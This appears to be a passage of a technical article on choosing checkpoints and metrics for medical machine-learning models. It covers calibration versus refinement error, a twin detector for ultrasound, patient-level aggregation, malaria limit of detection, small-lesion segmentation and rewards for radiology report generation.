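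and averaging over all such groups gives the loss of the whole model. The calibration error is zero when the predicted risk equals the observed frequency. The refinement error does not depend on *p* at all. It is small when the scores sort patients into groups that are nearly all ill or nearly all healthy. In the opening example, doubling the log-odds raised the calibration error from 0 to 0.127 and left the refinement error at 0.325. Other proper losses split in the same way with different formulas. For the Brier score the two parts are (*p* − *c*)² and *c*(1 − *c*).

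Two invented checkpoints show how the parts can move in opposite directions. Half of the patients are ill, and each checkpoint assigns the same confidence to all its predictions, whether for or against disease.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of each prediction | 80% | 98% |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 85% |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| of which calibration error | 0 | 0.181 |
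| of which refinement error | 0.500 | 0.423 |

A developer who selects by validation loss would choose the early checkpoint, although the late one makes a quarter fewer mistakes. If the developer corrected the late checkpoint's confidence from 98% to 85%, its loss would fall to 0.423.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turned this observation into a general result. Let *f* be the model and *g* any function that replaces its scores with other scores. For every proper loss,

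$$\text{refinement error}(f)=\min_{g}\ \text{loss}(g\circ f)$$

and the calibration error is the difference between the original loss and this minimum. The reason is short. All patients with the same score must receive the same replacement, and a proper loss is lowest when that replacement is the share of them who are ill. Ideal recalibration therefore puts *c* in place of *p* everywhere, which removes the first part of the loss and leaves the second.

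Earlier methods estimated calibration error by sorting predictions into bins, which gives biased estimates. With the new formula, a developer can fit a recalibration function and use the loss that remains as an estimate of refinement error. Developers can remove calibration error after training, but no adjustment of the scores can reduce refinement error, so Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error alone.

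### Selecting by the loss after recalibration

Their method, which they call "refine, then calibrate", has four steps.

1. Train for the full number of epochs. After each one, record the log-odds *z* that the checkpoint gives each validation patient.
2. Find the positive number *β* for which the rescaled risks σ(*βz*) have the lowest log loss on the validation set, where σ turns log-odds back into a probability.
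3. Keep the checkpoint whose loss is lowest after this rescaling.
4. Apply the chosen checkpoint's *β* to all its later predictions.

The second step is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a simplified form of the older Platt scaling. The temperature is 1/*β*. For the two invented checkpoints, *β* would be 1 for the early one and 0.45 for the late one, and the late checkpoint would then have the lower loss, 0.423 compared with 0.500. Because *β* is positive, rescaling never changes the order of the patients.

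Fitting one number per epoch takes little time. Berta and colleagues use the same validation patients to fit *β* and to compute the remaining loss, which makes the estimate slightly optimistic. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, but it worked no better, perhaps because a single number can't overfit much. Isotonic regression, which can fit any increasing function, can correct more kinds of miscalibration, but it did considerably worse as a recalibration method in their benchmark.

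Temperature scaling fits only one number, which is sometimes not enough. It stretches or shrinks the log-odds around zero, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. Suppose 10% of patients are ill and the developer trains with balanced cross-entropy, which here counts each sick patient nine times as much as each healthy one. A model that learns this task perfectly multiplies everyone's odds by nine, so it predicts 50% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. No temperature can correct that prediction, because its log-odds are zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Platt scaling can, because it fits σ(*az* + *b*), where *z* is the model's log-odds, and the constant *b* shifts all the log-odds together. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling removes all calibration error in an idealised case with two equally common classes, and they note that imbalanced data require the extra constant.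 Most diseases affect far fewer than 50% of patients, so a medical developer who measures ordinary log loss should normally include the constant.

### Results on images and tables

Berta and colleagues first tested the method on photographs. They trained two kinds of network, ten times each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (pictures of house numbers), for 300 epochs per run. They used a tenth of the training images as the validation set. They applied temperature scaling to every selected model, so the comparison is only between the checkpoints chosen under each criterion. The table gives the mean log loss on test images, with accuracy in brackets.

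| Network and images | Selected by validation loss | Selected by rescaled validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 (94.6%) | 0.154 (95.1%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 (73.2%) | 0.983 (73.0%) |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 (96.9%) | 0.119 (97.0%) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 (95.9%) | 0.120 (96.3%) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 (78.4%) | 0.771 (78.5%) |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 (97.3%) | 0.109 (97.3%) |

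Selecting by the rescaled loss never made test log loss worse, and it improved it by between 0 and about 4%. Accuracy rose by at most half a percentage point, and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, selecting by the plain Brier score did just as well. Overconfidence raises the Brier score less steeply than log loss, and Berta and colleagues recommend the Brier score to developers who do not want to fit a temperature after every epoch.

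Ranjan and colleagues had found larger gains a year earlier with a related procedure. On satellite images of land use, choosing checkpoints by their performance after adjustment instead of before lowered the error rate from 42.7% to 39.9%. But their adjustment also averaged the weights of successive checkpoints, and most of that gain must come from the averaging, because temperature scaling cannot change which category a checkpoint ranks first. On CIFAR-10, the choice made no difference with the original, nearly error-free labels (9.1% either way), but it lowered the error rate from 27.1% to 24.8% when about 17% of the labels were wrong.

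Much of medical prediction uses tables of patient characteristics, so tests on tabular data are more relevant to it than tests on photographs. Berta and colleagues trained XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 public tabular datasets, not specifically medical, with between 1,000 and 100,000 cases each. They tried 30 random hyperparameter settings per data split and used each criterion to choose both the setting and the stopping point. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, selecting by the rescaled loss instead of the raw loss lowered the test loss more often than not and frequently gave a better AUC. Selecting by accuracy often led to a poor log loss even after recalibration.

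The other 131 datasets gave much noisier results, with both large gains and large losses. The advantage became visible only at about 10,000 cases, which in these experiments meant a validation set of 1,600. Many medical projects have far fewer validation patients, so for them the support for the method comes more from its theory than from this benchmark. Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation or a more cautious recalibration for small validation sets, but they did not test how well these would fix the problem.

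On the larger datasets, the raw log loss reached its minimum earliest on average, followed by the rescaled loss, and accuracy peaked late in the run. Longer training is not always better, however. In a mathematical analysis of regularised logistic regression, where weaker regularisation corresponds to longer training, Berta and colleagues found that either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Calibration error usually does so when most features are about equally informative, and stopping at the lowest validation loss is then too early. If only a few of many features carry information, refinement error can reach its minimum first, which makes the same stopping point too late. They expect this second pattern in fields such as genomics and histopathology. In both cases, selecting by the rescaled loss gave a better model, with log loss up to 25% lower where the two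 minima were far apart.

Models that start from a large pretrained network can also be miscalibrated. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on each example only once are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning them for several epochs on a smaller dataset tends to make them overconfident.

### Forty epochs of a twin detector

Delahunt and colleagues saw validation loss rise in their twin detector, a network that scores each ultrasound exam for twins. Twins are the positive class because twin pregnancies carry higher risks. The exams consist of "blind sweeps", videos that the operator records by moving the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern. A team led by the University of North Carolina had collected them in Zambia and the United States.

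They trained the network for 40 epochs with balanced cross-entropy, in five-fold cross-validation. At every epoch they computed five measures on the validation exams. Two were the validation loss, which was again balanced cross-entropy, and the ordinary AUC. Two others reflected the clinical requirement of at least 90% specificity. One was the sensitivity at exactly 90% specificity. The other was the partial AUC, which they call "sliver AUC". If *u* is the false positive rate, it is

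$$\text{pAUC}_{90}=\frac{1}{0.1}\int_0^{0.1}\text{sensitivity}(u)\,du$$

or simply the average sensitivity over all specificities from 90% to 100%. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.05.

Delahunt and colleagues use two ROC curves to show how partial AUC differs from ordinary AUC. The first has an AUC of 0.96 and a partial AUC of 0.77, and the second has an AUC of 0.90 and a partial AUC of 0.82. This means the second curve's average sensitivity is five percentage points higher in the permitted region. The first curve has the higher overall AUC because of its average sensitivity at false positive rates above 10%, which works out to about 98%, compared with 91% for the second. The clinic cannot use that advantage because it requires a specificity of at least 90%.

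The fifth measure was the Fisher distance, the gap between the mean scores of twins and singletons divided by the sum of their standard deviations. The measures disagreed widely about the best epoch:

| Measure on the validation exams | Best epoch | Course of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | about 20 | flat afterwards |
| Validation loss | 22 | gets worse afterwards, with some noise |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29 | mostly stays at its maximum |
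| Fisher distance | 35 | rises steadily until then |
| Partial AUC | 39 | rises to the end of the run |

Plots of the scores also supported choosing a later checkpoint, because the scores of twins and singletons overlapped more at epoch 22 than at epochs 29 to 39. Delahunt and colleagues conclude that training much longer is better for the clinical task and that the validation loss curve does not show this. Early stopping with a patience of five epochs on validation loss would have ended training at epoch 27, before the sensitivity at 90% specificity reached its maximum. Training to the end and then choosing a checkpoint avoids the risk of stopping too early. Apicella and colleagues compare the two procedures across many datasets.

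The clinical measures also diverge from one another. Between epochs 29 and 39, partial AUC kept rising while sensitivity at 90% specificity hardly changed. Since partial AUC averages over specificities from 90% to 100%, these last gains must have come at specificities above 90%. They would benefit a programme operating at 95% or 98%, but for one operating at 90%, epoch 29 was about as good as epoch 39. Delahunt and colleagues treat 90% as a minimum, so either case could apply. Partial AUC was highest at epoch 39, the last epoch, so a longer run might have raised it further.

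The AUC can look flat while the partial AUC rises because the permitted region makes up only a tenth of the full area. An increase of 0.05 in partial AUC therefore adds only 0.005 to the AUC, which is hard to see on a plot or distinguish from noise.

### The twins that later checkpoints give up

Part of the improvement came from a change that made the network worse at recognising twins very early in pregnancy. Twins are hard to recognise before about 80 days (a little over 11 weeks), and every checkpoint gave these early twins lower scores than later twins. At epoch 22 their scores were still moderately high, but many singletons also scored well above zero. By epoch 35 the network gave the early twins very low scores, and the scores of singletons had also moved closer to zero. Delahunt and colleagues describe this as sacrificing lost-cause cases to separate all the others better.

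This exchange could account for much of the disagreement between the measures. A twin pregnancy with a score of 1% adds as much to the sum of log losses as 44 twin pregnancies with a score of 90%, so a few twin pregnancies with very low scores can raise the validation loss. Balanced cross-entropy amplifies this effect because it gives more weight to each exam from the rarer class. Sensitivity at 90% specificity does not change if the score of a twin pregnancy already below the threshold falls further. It improves when the scores of singletons fall, because the threshold can then be lowered and more of the later twins pass it. The AUC includes both effects, which may have cancelled out.

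Whether the exchange is good for patients depends on when women come for their scan. If nearly all come after the first trimester, or return for a later scan, the clinic loses little. A programme that scans most women at ten weeks would be better off with a checkpoint that still gives early twins a middling score, provided it can refer those women for a repeat scan. Neither validation loss nor partial AUC reflects when women are scanned, so choosing between checkpoints requires more information. Delahunt and colleagues noticed the pattern by plotting scores against gestational age, which is a good reason to look at such plots before choosing a single metric.

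### How far the twin experiment supports its conclusion

Delahunt and colleagues show the curves for one of the five validation folds. They say the other four behaved similarly but do not give their best epochs, so readers cannot tell whether partial AUC always peaked at the end or whether the gap between epochs 22 and 29 was typical.

A more serious weakness is that Delahunt and colleagues judged the later checkpoints on the same exams they had used to select them. They do not report the relevant comparison, which is between epoch 22 and epoch 29, 35 or 39 on women whose exams were not used in the selection.

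This matters because the dataset includes few women with twins. Global Health Labs' *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025), a presentation on the same project, lists 346 exams with more than one fetus, from 105 women with twins and one with triplets. The developers set aside a fifth of the dataset as a test set and divided the rest into five folds. If the checkpoint experiment used the same data, an even split would put about 55 positive exams from 17 women in each validation fold. One exam would then change sensitivity by almost two percentage points, and one woman with several similar exams could change it by more. The steady rise of partial AUC over many epochs makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because successive checkpoints are tested on the same few women, so their errors are related.

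Global Health Labs evaluated the finished twin detectors on the test set. The models from the five folds had AUCs of 0.930 to 0.947, sensitivities of 82.1% to 87.2% and specificities of 92.0% to 95.7%. Averaging the scores of two of the models gave an AUC of 0.951, with 89.7% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity. All of them met the specificity requirement on new women. The detectors performed well, but the presentation includes no results for earlier checkpoints of the same models, so it is unclear whether late stopping was the reason.

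Overconfidence alone could also produce some of the supporting evidence. The Fisher distance depends on the scale of the scores, so it can change when the log-odds stretch, even if the order of the exams stays the same. Delahunt and colleagues also point out that sensitivity and specificity changed more slowly with the threshold in later epochs, which they interpret as greater robustness. But stretching the log-odds pushes scores towards 0 and 1 and leaves fewer in between, which can make both measures change more slowly even if the model has not improved. Stretching that preserves the order of the exams does not change sensitivity at 90% specificity or partial AUC, so the argument depends mostly on these two measures.

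### What recalibration could explain and what it could not

The experiment compares raw validation loss with clinical measures but omits the obvious alternative, validation loss after recalibration, so it is hard to say why raw loss did badly. It may have failed because it ignores the operating region, as Delahunt and colleagues believe, or because the network became overconfident. If overconfidence was the cause, the method of Berta and colleagues might have selected a later checkpoint without any clinical input.

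Overconfidence could explain the whole rise in validation loss after epoch 22. The AUC was flat over the same period, and stretched log-odds raise the loss without changing the AUC. The finished models also seem to differ in calibration, since Global Health Labs used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 for the five folds to obtain fairly similar specificities. If overconfidence was the main cause, the loss after recalibration would have stayed level or continued to fall, and selecting by it might well have led to an epoch in the thirties.

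Sensitivity at 90% specificity rose until epoch 29, and partial AUC rose until epoch 39. Overconfidence cannot explain these rises, because rescaling the network's outputs changes neither measure. Unless the rises were noise, the network had changed the order in which it ranked the exams. Whether recalibrated loss would have favoured the new order depends on what happened outside the permitted region, because it is still a log loss and counts thresholds that the clinic never uses. For example, models A and B were already calibrated, so recalibration would not have changed the choice between them.

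The same can happen when a model stops predicting difficult cases well. For example, two checkpoints might each sort 1,000 exams, 100 of them of twins, into groups by score.

| | Checkpoint C | Checkpoint D |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 70 twins, 90 singletons | 75 twins, 90 singletons |
| Middle scores | 28 twins, 270 singletons | none |
| Low scores | 2 twins, 540 singletons | 25 twins, 810 singletons |
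| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 70% | 75% |
| Log loss after ideal recalibration | 0.216 | 0.226 |

Checkpoint D finds five more twins than C at the specificity the clinic requires, but it leaves the remaining 25 mixed in with the singletons. C places most of the twins it misses in a middle group, which is why it has the lower recalibrated loss and the lower balanced cross-entropy after recalibration (0.396 against 0.455). C also has the higher AUC. Only a criterion that concentrates on the permitted region selects D. If the later checkpoints of the twin detector resembled D, as the abandoned early twins suggest they might, finding them required a clinical figure of merit.

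A fairly simple analysis could distinguish the two explanations. For each of the five folds, the developers would pick one checkpoint by raw validation loss, one by validation loss after recalibration with a slope and a constant, and one by sensitivity at 90% specificity. They would set each checkpoint's threshold on the validation exams, then compare sensitivity and specificity on the women in the test set. If the second and third checkpoints did equally well, recalibration would be enough for this detector, and the developers could have found a good stopping point before anyone chose the 90% specificity target.

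## Scoring images, cells or words when the decision concerns a patient

The twin detector produced one score for a whole ultrasound exam, but many medical models score smaller units, such as a video frame, a blood cell, a pixel of a scan or a word of a report. Developers usually compute validation loss over these units, while clinicians need a result for each patient, so some rule has to turn the unit scores into a patient's result. Because that rule is rarely a plain average, a model that scores units better can give worse results at the patient level.

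### From seven frames to one patient

Suppose a device takes seven frames of each patient's blood, a model classifies each frame as positive or negative, and the device calls a patient positive if any frame is positive. The model wrongly flags 10% of the frames from healthy people, so its frame-level specificity is 90%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven frames of a healthy person are negative is 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the patient-level specificity is 48%. If instead 10% of healthy people have all seven frames flagged and the rest have none, the patient-level specificity is 90%.

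The device could also require more than one positive frame. If the model flags 70% of the frames from sick people, the results are:

| Positive frames required | Specificity if errors are independent | Specificity if errors coincide | Sensitivity if errors are independent | Sensitivity if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 48% | 90% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 2 of 7 | 85% | 90% | 99.6% | 70% |
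| 3 of 7 | 97% | 90% | 97% | 70% |

Independent errors greatly reduce specificity when one positive frame is enough, but they help when the device requires three, because correct results on other frames can then offset an error on one. Real errors are usually neither fully independent nor fully shared. A badly stained slide, for example, tends to affect every image taken from it.

Frame-level cross-entropy and AUC ignore which patient each frame came from. Cross-entropy adds up one term per frame, and AUC compares every positive frame with every negative one. Suppose a patient is flagged whenever the model flags any of their frames. Two false-positive frames then cause two false alarms if they come from different healthy people, but only one if they come from the same healthy person. The frame-level loss and AUC are the same in both cases.

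### The coagulation detector

The first experiment of Delahunt and colleagues tests whether this matters when developers choose hyperparameters. It involves *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm whose young circulate in the blood. People with very large numbers of these young worms can react dangerously to a drug used in mass treatment against river blindness, so health workers test for the worm first and do not give the drug to heavily infected people. The test device films fresh blood at seven places along a capillary tube to detect movement. If a delay has allowed the blood to coagulate, the worms cannot move, and the device may miss a dangerous infection. The developers therefore needed a second model to recognise coagulated samples.

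The study took one still frame from each of the seven videos and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Its inputs describe the frame's frequency spectrum, because coagulated blood looks like a checkerboard. Each frame has its own training label and score. The patient's result is the score of the *N*th video, presumably counted from the highest, and *N* is a hyperparameter.

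Delahunt and colleagues tuned hyperparameters with hyperopt, which proposes new settings based on how earlier ones performed. They ran the search twice, once guided by AUC over frames and once by AUC over patients, and kept everything else the same. Both searches used five-fold cross-validation. Because the five models can have different score scales, the team shifted and rescaled each fold's scores so that the uncoagulated samples had the same median and spread in every fold, and then pooled the scores.

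The best settings from the two searches had very similar frame-level ROC curves, but the search guided by patient-level AUC produced a much better patient-level curve. The team also sorted all the settings tried in each search by the AUC that had guided it. In both searches, the other AUC showed no visible trend, and they conclude that the frame-level and patient-level optima are not correlated. They present these results as plots without AUC values, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

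The better patient-level curve is weak evidence by itself because the team evaluated the chosen settings on the same validation folds it had used to choose them, as in the twin experiment.

The lack of correlation is more informative because it does not depend on selecting a single best model. It may still overstate the disconnect, because Hyperopt concentrates on settings that have done well, and differences among settings with nearly equal frame-level AUCs may be mostly noise. Frame-level AUC could still help reject bad settings even if it cannot rank the good ones.

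A simpler possible explanation is that the frame-level search had no basis for choosing *N*. Frame-level AUC does not depend on *N*, which only matters once the frames are combined. If both searches varied *N*, as seems likely, the frame-level search ended with whatever value its best setting happened to include. The table above shows how much the choice of *N* can matter for an unchanged frame classifier. The developers could have tested this explanation by taking the classifier with the best frame-level AUC and choosing only *N* by patient-level AUC. If that had worked as well as the full patient-level search, the lesson would be narrower, namely that only the rule for combining frames needs a patient-level measure and any sensible measure will do for the rest.

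Both searches used AUC, so the experiment compares two units of analysis rather than a loss with a clinical metric. The software did not give access to the support vector machine's training loss, but Delahunt and colleagues computed a version of it by hand and report that it gave similar results to frame-level AUC.

### Why train on objects at all

Even when the decision concerns a patient, Delahunt and colleagues advise against training on patients directly, for three reasons. First, medical datasets usually contain few patients and many more objects. This experiment had seven times as many objects as patients, and the ratio is in the thousands when the objects are cells. A loss with one term per patient is therefore coarser than a loss over objects, which changes smoothly. Second, objects are easier to learn. A neural network is well suited to recognising a parasite in a small picture,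 but identifying an infected patient is harder to frame as an image-recognition task. Third, clinicians often look for the objects themselves, so a system that can show them the suspicious cells is easier to trust and to fit into their work.

Developers train models on individual images, cells or words, and use patient-level measures only to choose among the trained models. But a measure computed from 50 patients is as coarse for choosing a model as it is for training one, even if those patients supply thousands of cells.

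### How false positives limit malaria diagnosis

Malaria microscopy involves millions of objects per patient, because a microlitre of blood contains about 5 million red blood cells. According to *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning, 2024), WHO's criteria for evaluating microscopists imply that a diagnosis should be reliable down to roughly 100 parasites per microlitre, or one per 50,000 red cells. At that density, a cell classifier with an AUC of 0.999 can still produce 50 false positives for every parasite.

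The AUC also depends on what the developers count as a negative object. They can include only the specks that closely resemble parasites, every dark blob, or every pixel. Adding easy negatives raises the AUC without removing any false positives. Precision, the share of flagged objects that are parasites, similarly depends on how many parasites the samples contain. A precision of 99% in samples with 10,000 parasites per microlitre corresponds to about 100 false positives per microlitre. With the same number of false positives, the precision at 100 parasites per microlitre is 50%.

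Pooling objects from different patients can also hide missed infections. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning give the example of four infected people, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. If an algorithm finds nearly all the parasites in the first person and none in the others, its object-level sensitivity is 98%, but it has diagnosed only one of the four patients. They call this example realistic because slides differ so much in staining and debris.

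Their alternative is to estimate the lowest parasite density that the system can reliably detect. For each uninfected patient, they count the false positives per microlitre, *F*. For each infected patient, they calculate the share of parasites that the algorithm finds, *S*. The system diagnoses malaria when the number of flagged objects per microlitre reaches a threshold *T*. To keep about 95% of uninfected patients below the threshold, they set

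$$T=\mu(F)+1.65\,\sigma(F)$$

where *μ* is the mean over patients and *σ* the standard deviation. The hardest infected patient to diagnose is one with an unusually clean slide, which contributes only *μ*(*F*) − 1.65*σ*(*F*) false positives. The parasites have to make up the difference. If the patient has *L* parasites per microlitre, the algorithm finds about *Lμ*(*S*) of them, so the count just reaches the threshold when

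$$L\,\mu(S)+\mu(F)-1.65\,\sigma(F)=\mu(F)+1.65\,\sigma(F)$$

which gives the limit of detection

$$L=\frac{3.3\,\sigma(F)}{\mu(S)}$$

Developers can correct for the mean number of false positives by raising the threshold, but they cannot correct for the variation between patients, because they don't know in advance whether a given slide will be clean or dirty. With an average sensitivity of 80%, a detection limit of 100 parasites per microlitre requires a standard deviation of no more than about 24 false positives per microlitre of blood, which contains 5 million red cells.

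Ranking classifiers by limit of detection can reverse their object-level ranking. Suppose one classifier finds 90% of parasites and its false positives have a standard deviation of 60 per microlitre, while another finds 70% with a standard deviation of 20. Their limits of detection are 220 and 94 per microlitre, so only the less sensitive classifier meets the requirement.

Developers can use the formula to select an operating point. For each candidate threshold on the object scores, they compute *F* on uninfected validation patients, set *T* to reach the required patient-level specificity, and estimate *L*. They then keep the threshold with the lowest *L*. This does not require validation patients with very few parasites, who are hard to find, because *S* can be measured in heavier infections. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning report that the estimates of *L* were slightly optimistic in their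 development work, but that lower estimates consistently went with better patient-level accuracy in held-out samples with few parasites and in field trials. A selection criterion needs this kind of evidence, although theirs comes from experience and not from a controlled comparison.

False-positive counts often don't follow the normal distribution that the derivation assumes, because most slides are fairly clean and a few are very dirty. In such cases the team replaces the mean with the median and measures the spread separately on each side of it. Clinics also differ in their stains and slides, so the same model may need different thresholds and reach different limits of detection from one clinic to another. In field trials, even the team's own algorithms, which it considers the most effective for this kind of diagnosis, fell short of clinical requirements.

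### One classifier for two clinical tasks

An earlier system from the same group shows how much the clinical task matters. Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images*, used slides from 765 patients in more than 12 countries. Their neural networks separated parasites from the most difficult lookalikes with an AUC of 0.99. At the setting that correctly cleared 90% of uninfected samples, the system still averaged about 1,600 false positives per microlitre. By their rough estimates, five earlier systems produced between 5,000 and 70,000.

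Next to 100 parasites per microlitre, 1,600 false positives are far too many. But the group used a different type of slide for diagnosis. They designed this system partly to count parasites in heavy infections, which researchers do to measure how fast a drug clears them from the blood. For a patient with *P* parasites per microlitre, the expected relative error of the count is about

$$\frac{\sigma(S)}{\mu(S)}+\frac{\sigma(F)}{\mu(S)}\cdot\frac{1}{P}$$

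At the setting used for counting, the first term was 0.13 and *σ*(*F*)/*μ*(*S*) was 6,000. At 60,000 parasites per microlitre, the expected error is therefore 0.13 + 6,000/60,000, or 23%, just within the 25% that such studies aim for. The median error was 18% on 24 held-out slides that the group had counted itself and 31% on 81 slides counted in the field. The same *σ*(*F*)/*μ*(*S*) gives a limit of detection of almost 20,000 parasites per microlitre, about 200 times too high for diagnosis. No single object-level figure ranks classifiers correctly for both tasks, because counting heavy infections requires sensitivity to vary little between patients, while diagnosing light ones requires this of the false-positive count.

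Some developers try to reduce missed infections but count them per cell. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, trained two networks on a public collection of 27,558 cell images, half of them infected. They argue, much like Delahunt and colleagues, that the most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best for screening. They chose the threshold that maximised F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity, on validation images. This lowered the deeper network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. In the test set, the number of infected cells it missed fell from 177 to 61 out of 2,067, while false alarms rose from about 34 to 173 among 2,067 uninfected cells.

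Among the 5 million red cells in a microlitre of blood, those false-alarm rates would produce about 82,000 and 418,000 false positives. If the variation between patients grew in the same proportion, the limit of detection would become almost five times higher. The threshold that misses fewer infected cells would then miss more patients with light infections. This calculation is rough because error rates on a curated collection of cell images may not hold for whole slides. Dehbi and colleagues do not claim to diagnose patients, and they call for validation on data grouped by patient. The public images carry no patient identifiers, so nobody can compute a patient-level measure from them.

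### Lesions of a few voxels

A segmentation model outlines tumours or other lesions by classifying every pixel, or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a brain scan. Developers usually train it with a combination of cross-entropy and the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true volumes divided by the sum of the two. Both depend mostly on large lesions. If a prediction is perfect except that it misses a share *q* of the total lesion volume,

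$$\text{Dice}=1-\frac{q}{2-q}$$

Doctors use the number of lesions to diagnose multiple sclerosis and the appearance of new ones to monitor it. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (Luu, Pavlovskiy and Tuchinov, 2026) cites a finding that lesions smaller than 10 mm² make up nearly 20% of all lesions but only about 1% of the lesion load. A model that missed all of these but segmented everything else perfectly would still have a Dice coefficient of 0.995. *Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025) shows a prediction for brain metastases that correctly outlines only 3 of 16 tumours but has a Dice loss close to zero.

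Luu and colleagues kept the network the same and added two terms to the training loss. One gives small and large lesions nearly equal weight. The other takes the highest probability that the network assigns to any voxel of a lesion, and adds the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over lesions. A lesion whose highest probability is 0.01 contributes 4.6 to this average whether it has five voxels or five thousand. They tested the result on 12 scans from six patients:

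| | Default loss | With lesion-level terms |
|---|---|---|
| Small lesions found | 79.6% | 87.3% |
| Lesions missed per scan | 4.95 | 2.57 |
| Dice coefficient | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| F1 over lesions | 0.843 | 0.757 |

The new model found more small lesions in all six patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 3 to 16 percentage points. In one scan, it found about 11 more lesions while the Dice coefficient stayed at 0.85. On a second dataset, it raised the share of small lesions found from 53.7% to 61.8%.

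The gain came with many tiny false positives, which lowered F1. Deleting every predicted spot of fewer than five voxels cut the difference in F1 from 0.086 to 0.017 and kept most of the gain in small lesions. On the second dataset, without this clean-up, F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.471.

These two models have almost the same Dice score. The new model finds a larger share of small lesions, but the default has a higher lesion F1. If a radiologist reviews every mark, the new model may be preferable, because a false spot is probably easier to dismiss than a missed lesion is to discover. If software counts the lesions automatically to monitor a patient, the default model or the cleaned-up version would be safer, because false spots could look like new disease activity. "Lesion-level" is therefore too vague a description of the clinical requirement.

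The experiment also shows that a lesion-level selection criterion can help only if at least one candidate model responds to small lesions. In 82% of lesions of up to 10 mm³, the highest probability the default model predicted was below 0.1, so lowering the decision threshold would have recovered few of them. Four other network designs trained with the same loss did not find more small lesions.

Bouteille and colleagues tested another lesion-level loss on five brain MRI datasets. It divides the scan into regions, one around each lesion, and weights every region equally. The share of lesions found rose on four of the datasets. Precision also rose on two of those four and hardly changed on a third. The fourth was BraTS, a collection of glioma scans, which often show a single large tumour. There the share of lesions found rose from 45% to 53%, but precision fell from 77% to 5%. The team suspects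 that the annotations contained small erroneous fragments near the main tumour, which the loss treated as separate lesions. The Dice coefficient was 0.917 for both models, so it reflected neither the additional lesions found nor the drop in precision.

An evaluation also has to define when a lesion counts as found. Luu and colleagues counted a lesion as found if the prediction overlapped a single voxel of it, though their gain remained about eight percentage points when they required the prediction to cover half of the lesion. *Adaptive Post-Processing Drives Instance-Level Detection in Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2026) describes a competition that requires the overlap to be at least 25% of the combined area of prediction and lesion. A prediction with 20.9% scored zero, the same as no prediction. A cutoff like this makes the score easier to interpret, but small changes in an outline can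 then change which of two models ranks higher.

### Words that reverse a finding

Models that write radiology reports have the same problem with words. Developers train them to give a high probability to each word of a radiologist's report, given the image and the words before it. The validation loss is the average of −log *p* over all the words, where *p* is that probability, so "no" counts as much as "the".

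Suppose a radiologist's 100-word reference report contains the phrase "no pneumothorax", meaning that the lung has not collapsed. Model X gives the word "no" a probability of 95%, and model Y gives it only 40%, so Y may well report a collapsed lung. Y's loss on that word is 0.87 higher than X's, which adds less than 0.01 to its average loss per word. If Y gives each of the other 99 words a probability of 71% and X gives each 70%, Y's total loss on those words is 1.40 lower. Y then has the lower validation loss because it predicts the radiologist's usual phrases slightly better, even though wrongly reporting a collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest drain.

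*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with rare words. Most of a report is template phrases such as "the heart size is", so training on word probabilities encourages a model to reproduce them and overlook infrequent findings such as a tumour or a fracture.

They start with a model trained in the ordinary way and continue with reinforcement learning, which does not require a differentiable measure. The model generates several reports for the same X-ray, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the words of the higher-scoring reports more likely. A program called CheXbert extracts 14 labels, such as whether a pneumothorax is present, from both the generated report and the radiologist's, and the reward is the F1 score between the two sets. In a second phase,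 they add a small reward for similarity of wording, to keep the text fluent.

A reversed finding lowers this reward substantially. If a radiologist's report and the generated report contain the same two positive findings, the F1 is 1. If the generated report also wrongly includes a pneumothorax, the F1 drops to 0.8.

Lu and colleagues further strengthened the training signal for words that most influence CheXbert's labels, or that distinguish one generated report from the others. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with reports, their method reached an F1 of 0.516 using a fifth of the available reinforcement-learning examples. At that F1, many findings are still wrong or missing. The 14 labels also omit which lung is affected and how severe the problem is. Because CheXbert is commonly used to evaluate reports as well as to train models, some of a high score may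 reflect wording that suits CheXbert.

RadGraph F1, another clinical measure, has worked badly as a reward. It compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between them. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on it improved only RadGraph F1 and produced very short reports. Training on BERTScore or GLEU, which compare the text of the reports, or on RadCliQ, a composite measure, improved all seven measures, and RadCliQ gave the best results on four. *REVA-PO* (2026) reports that RadGraph F1 can give a higher score to an incoherent string of common medical terms than to a more useful report. Models trained on BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, did better on the other language and clinical measures than models trained on RadGraph F1.

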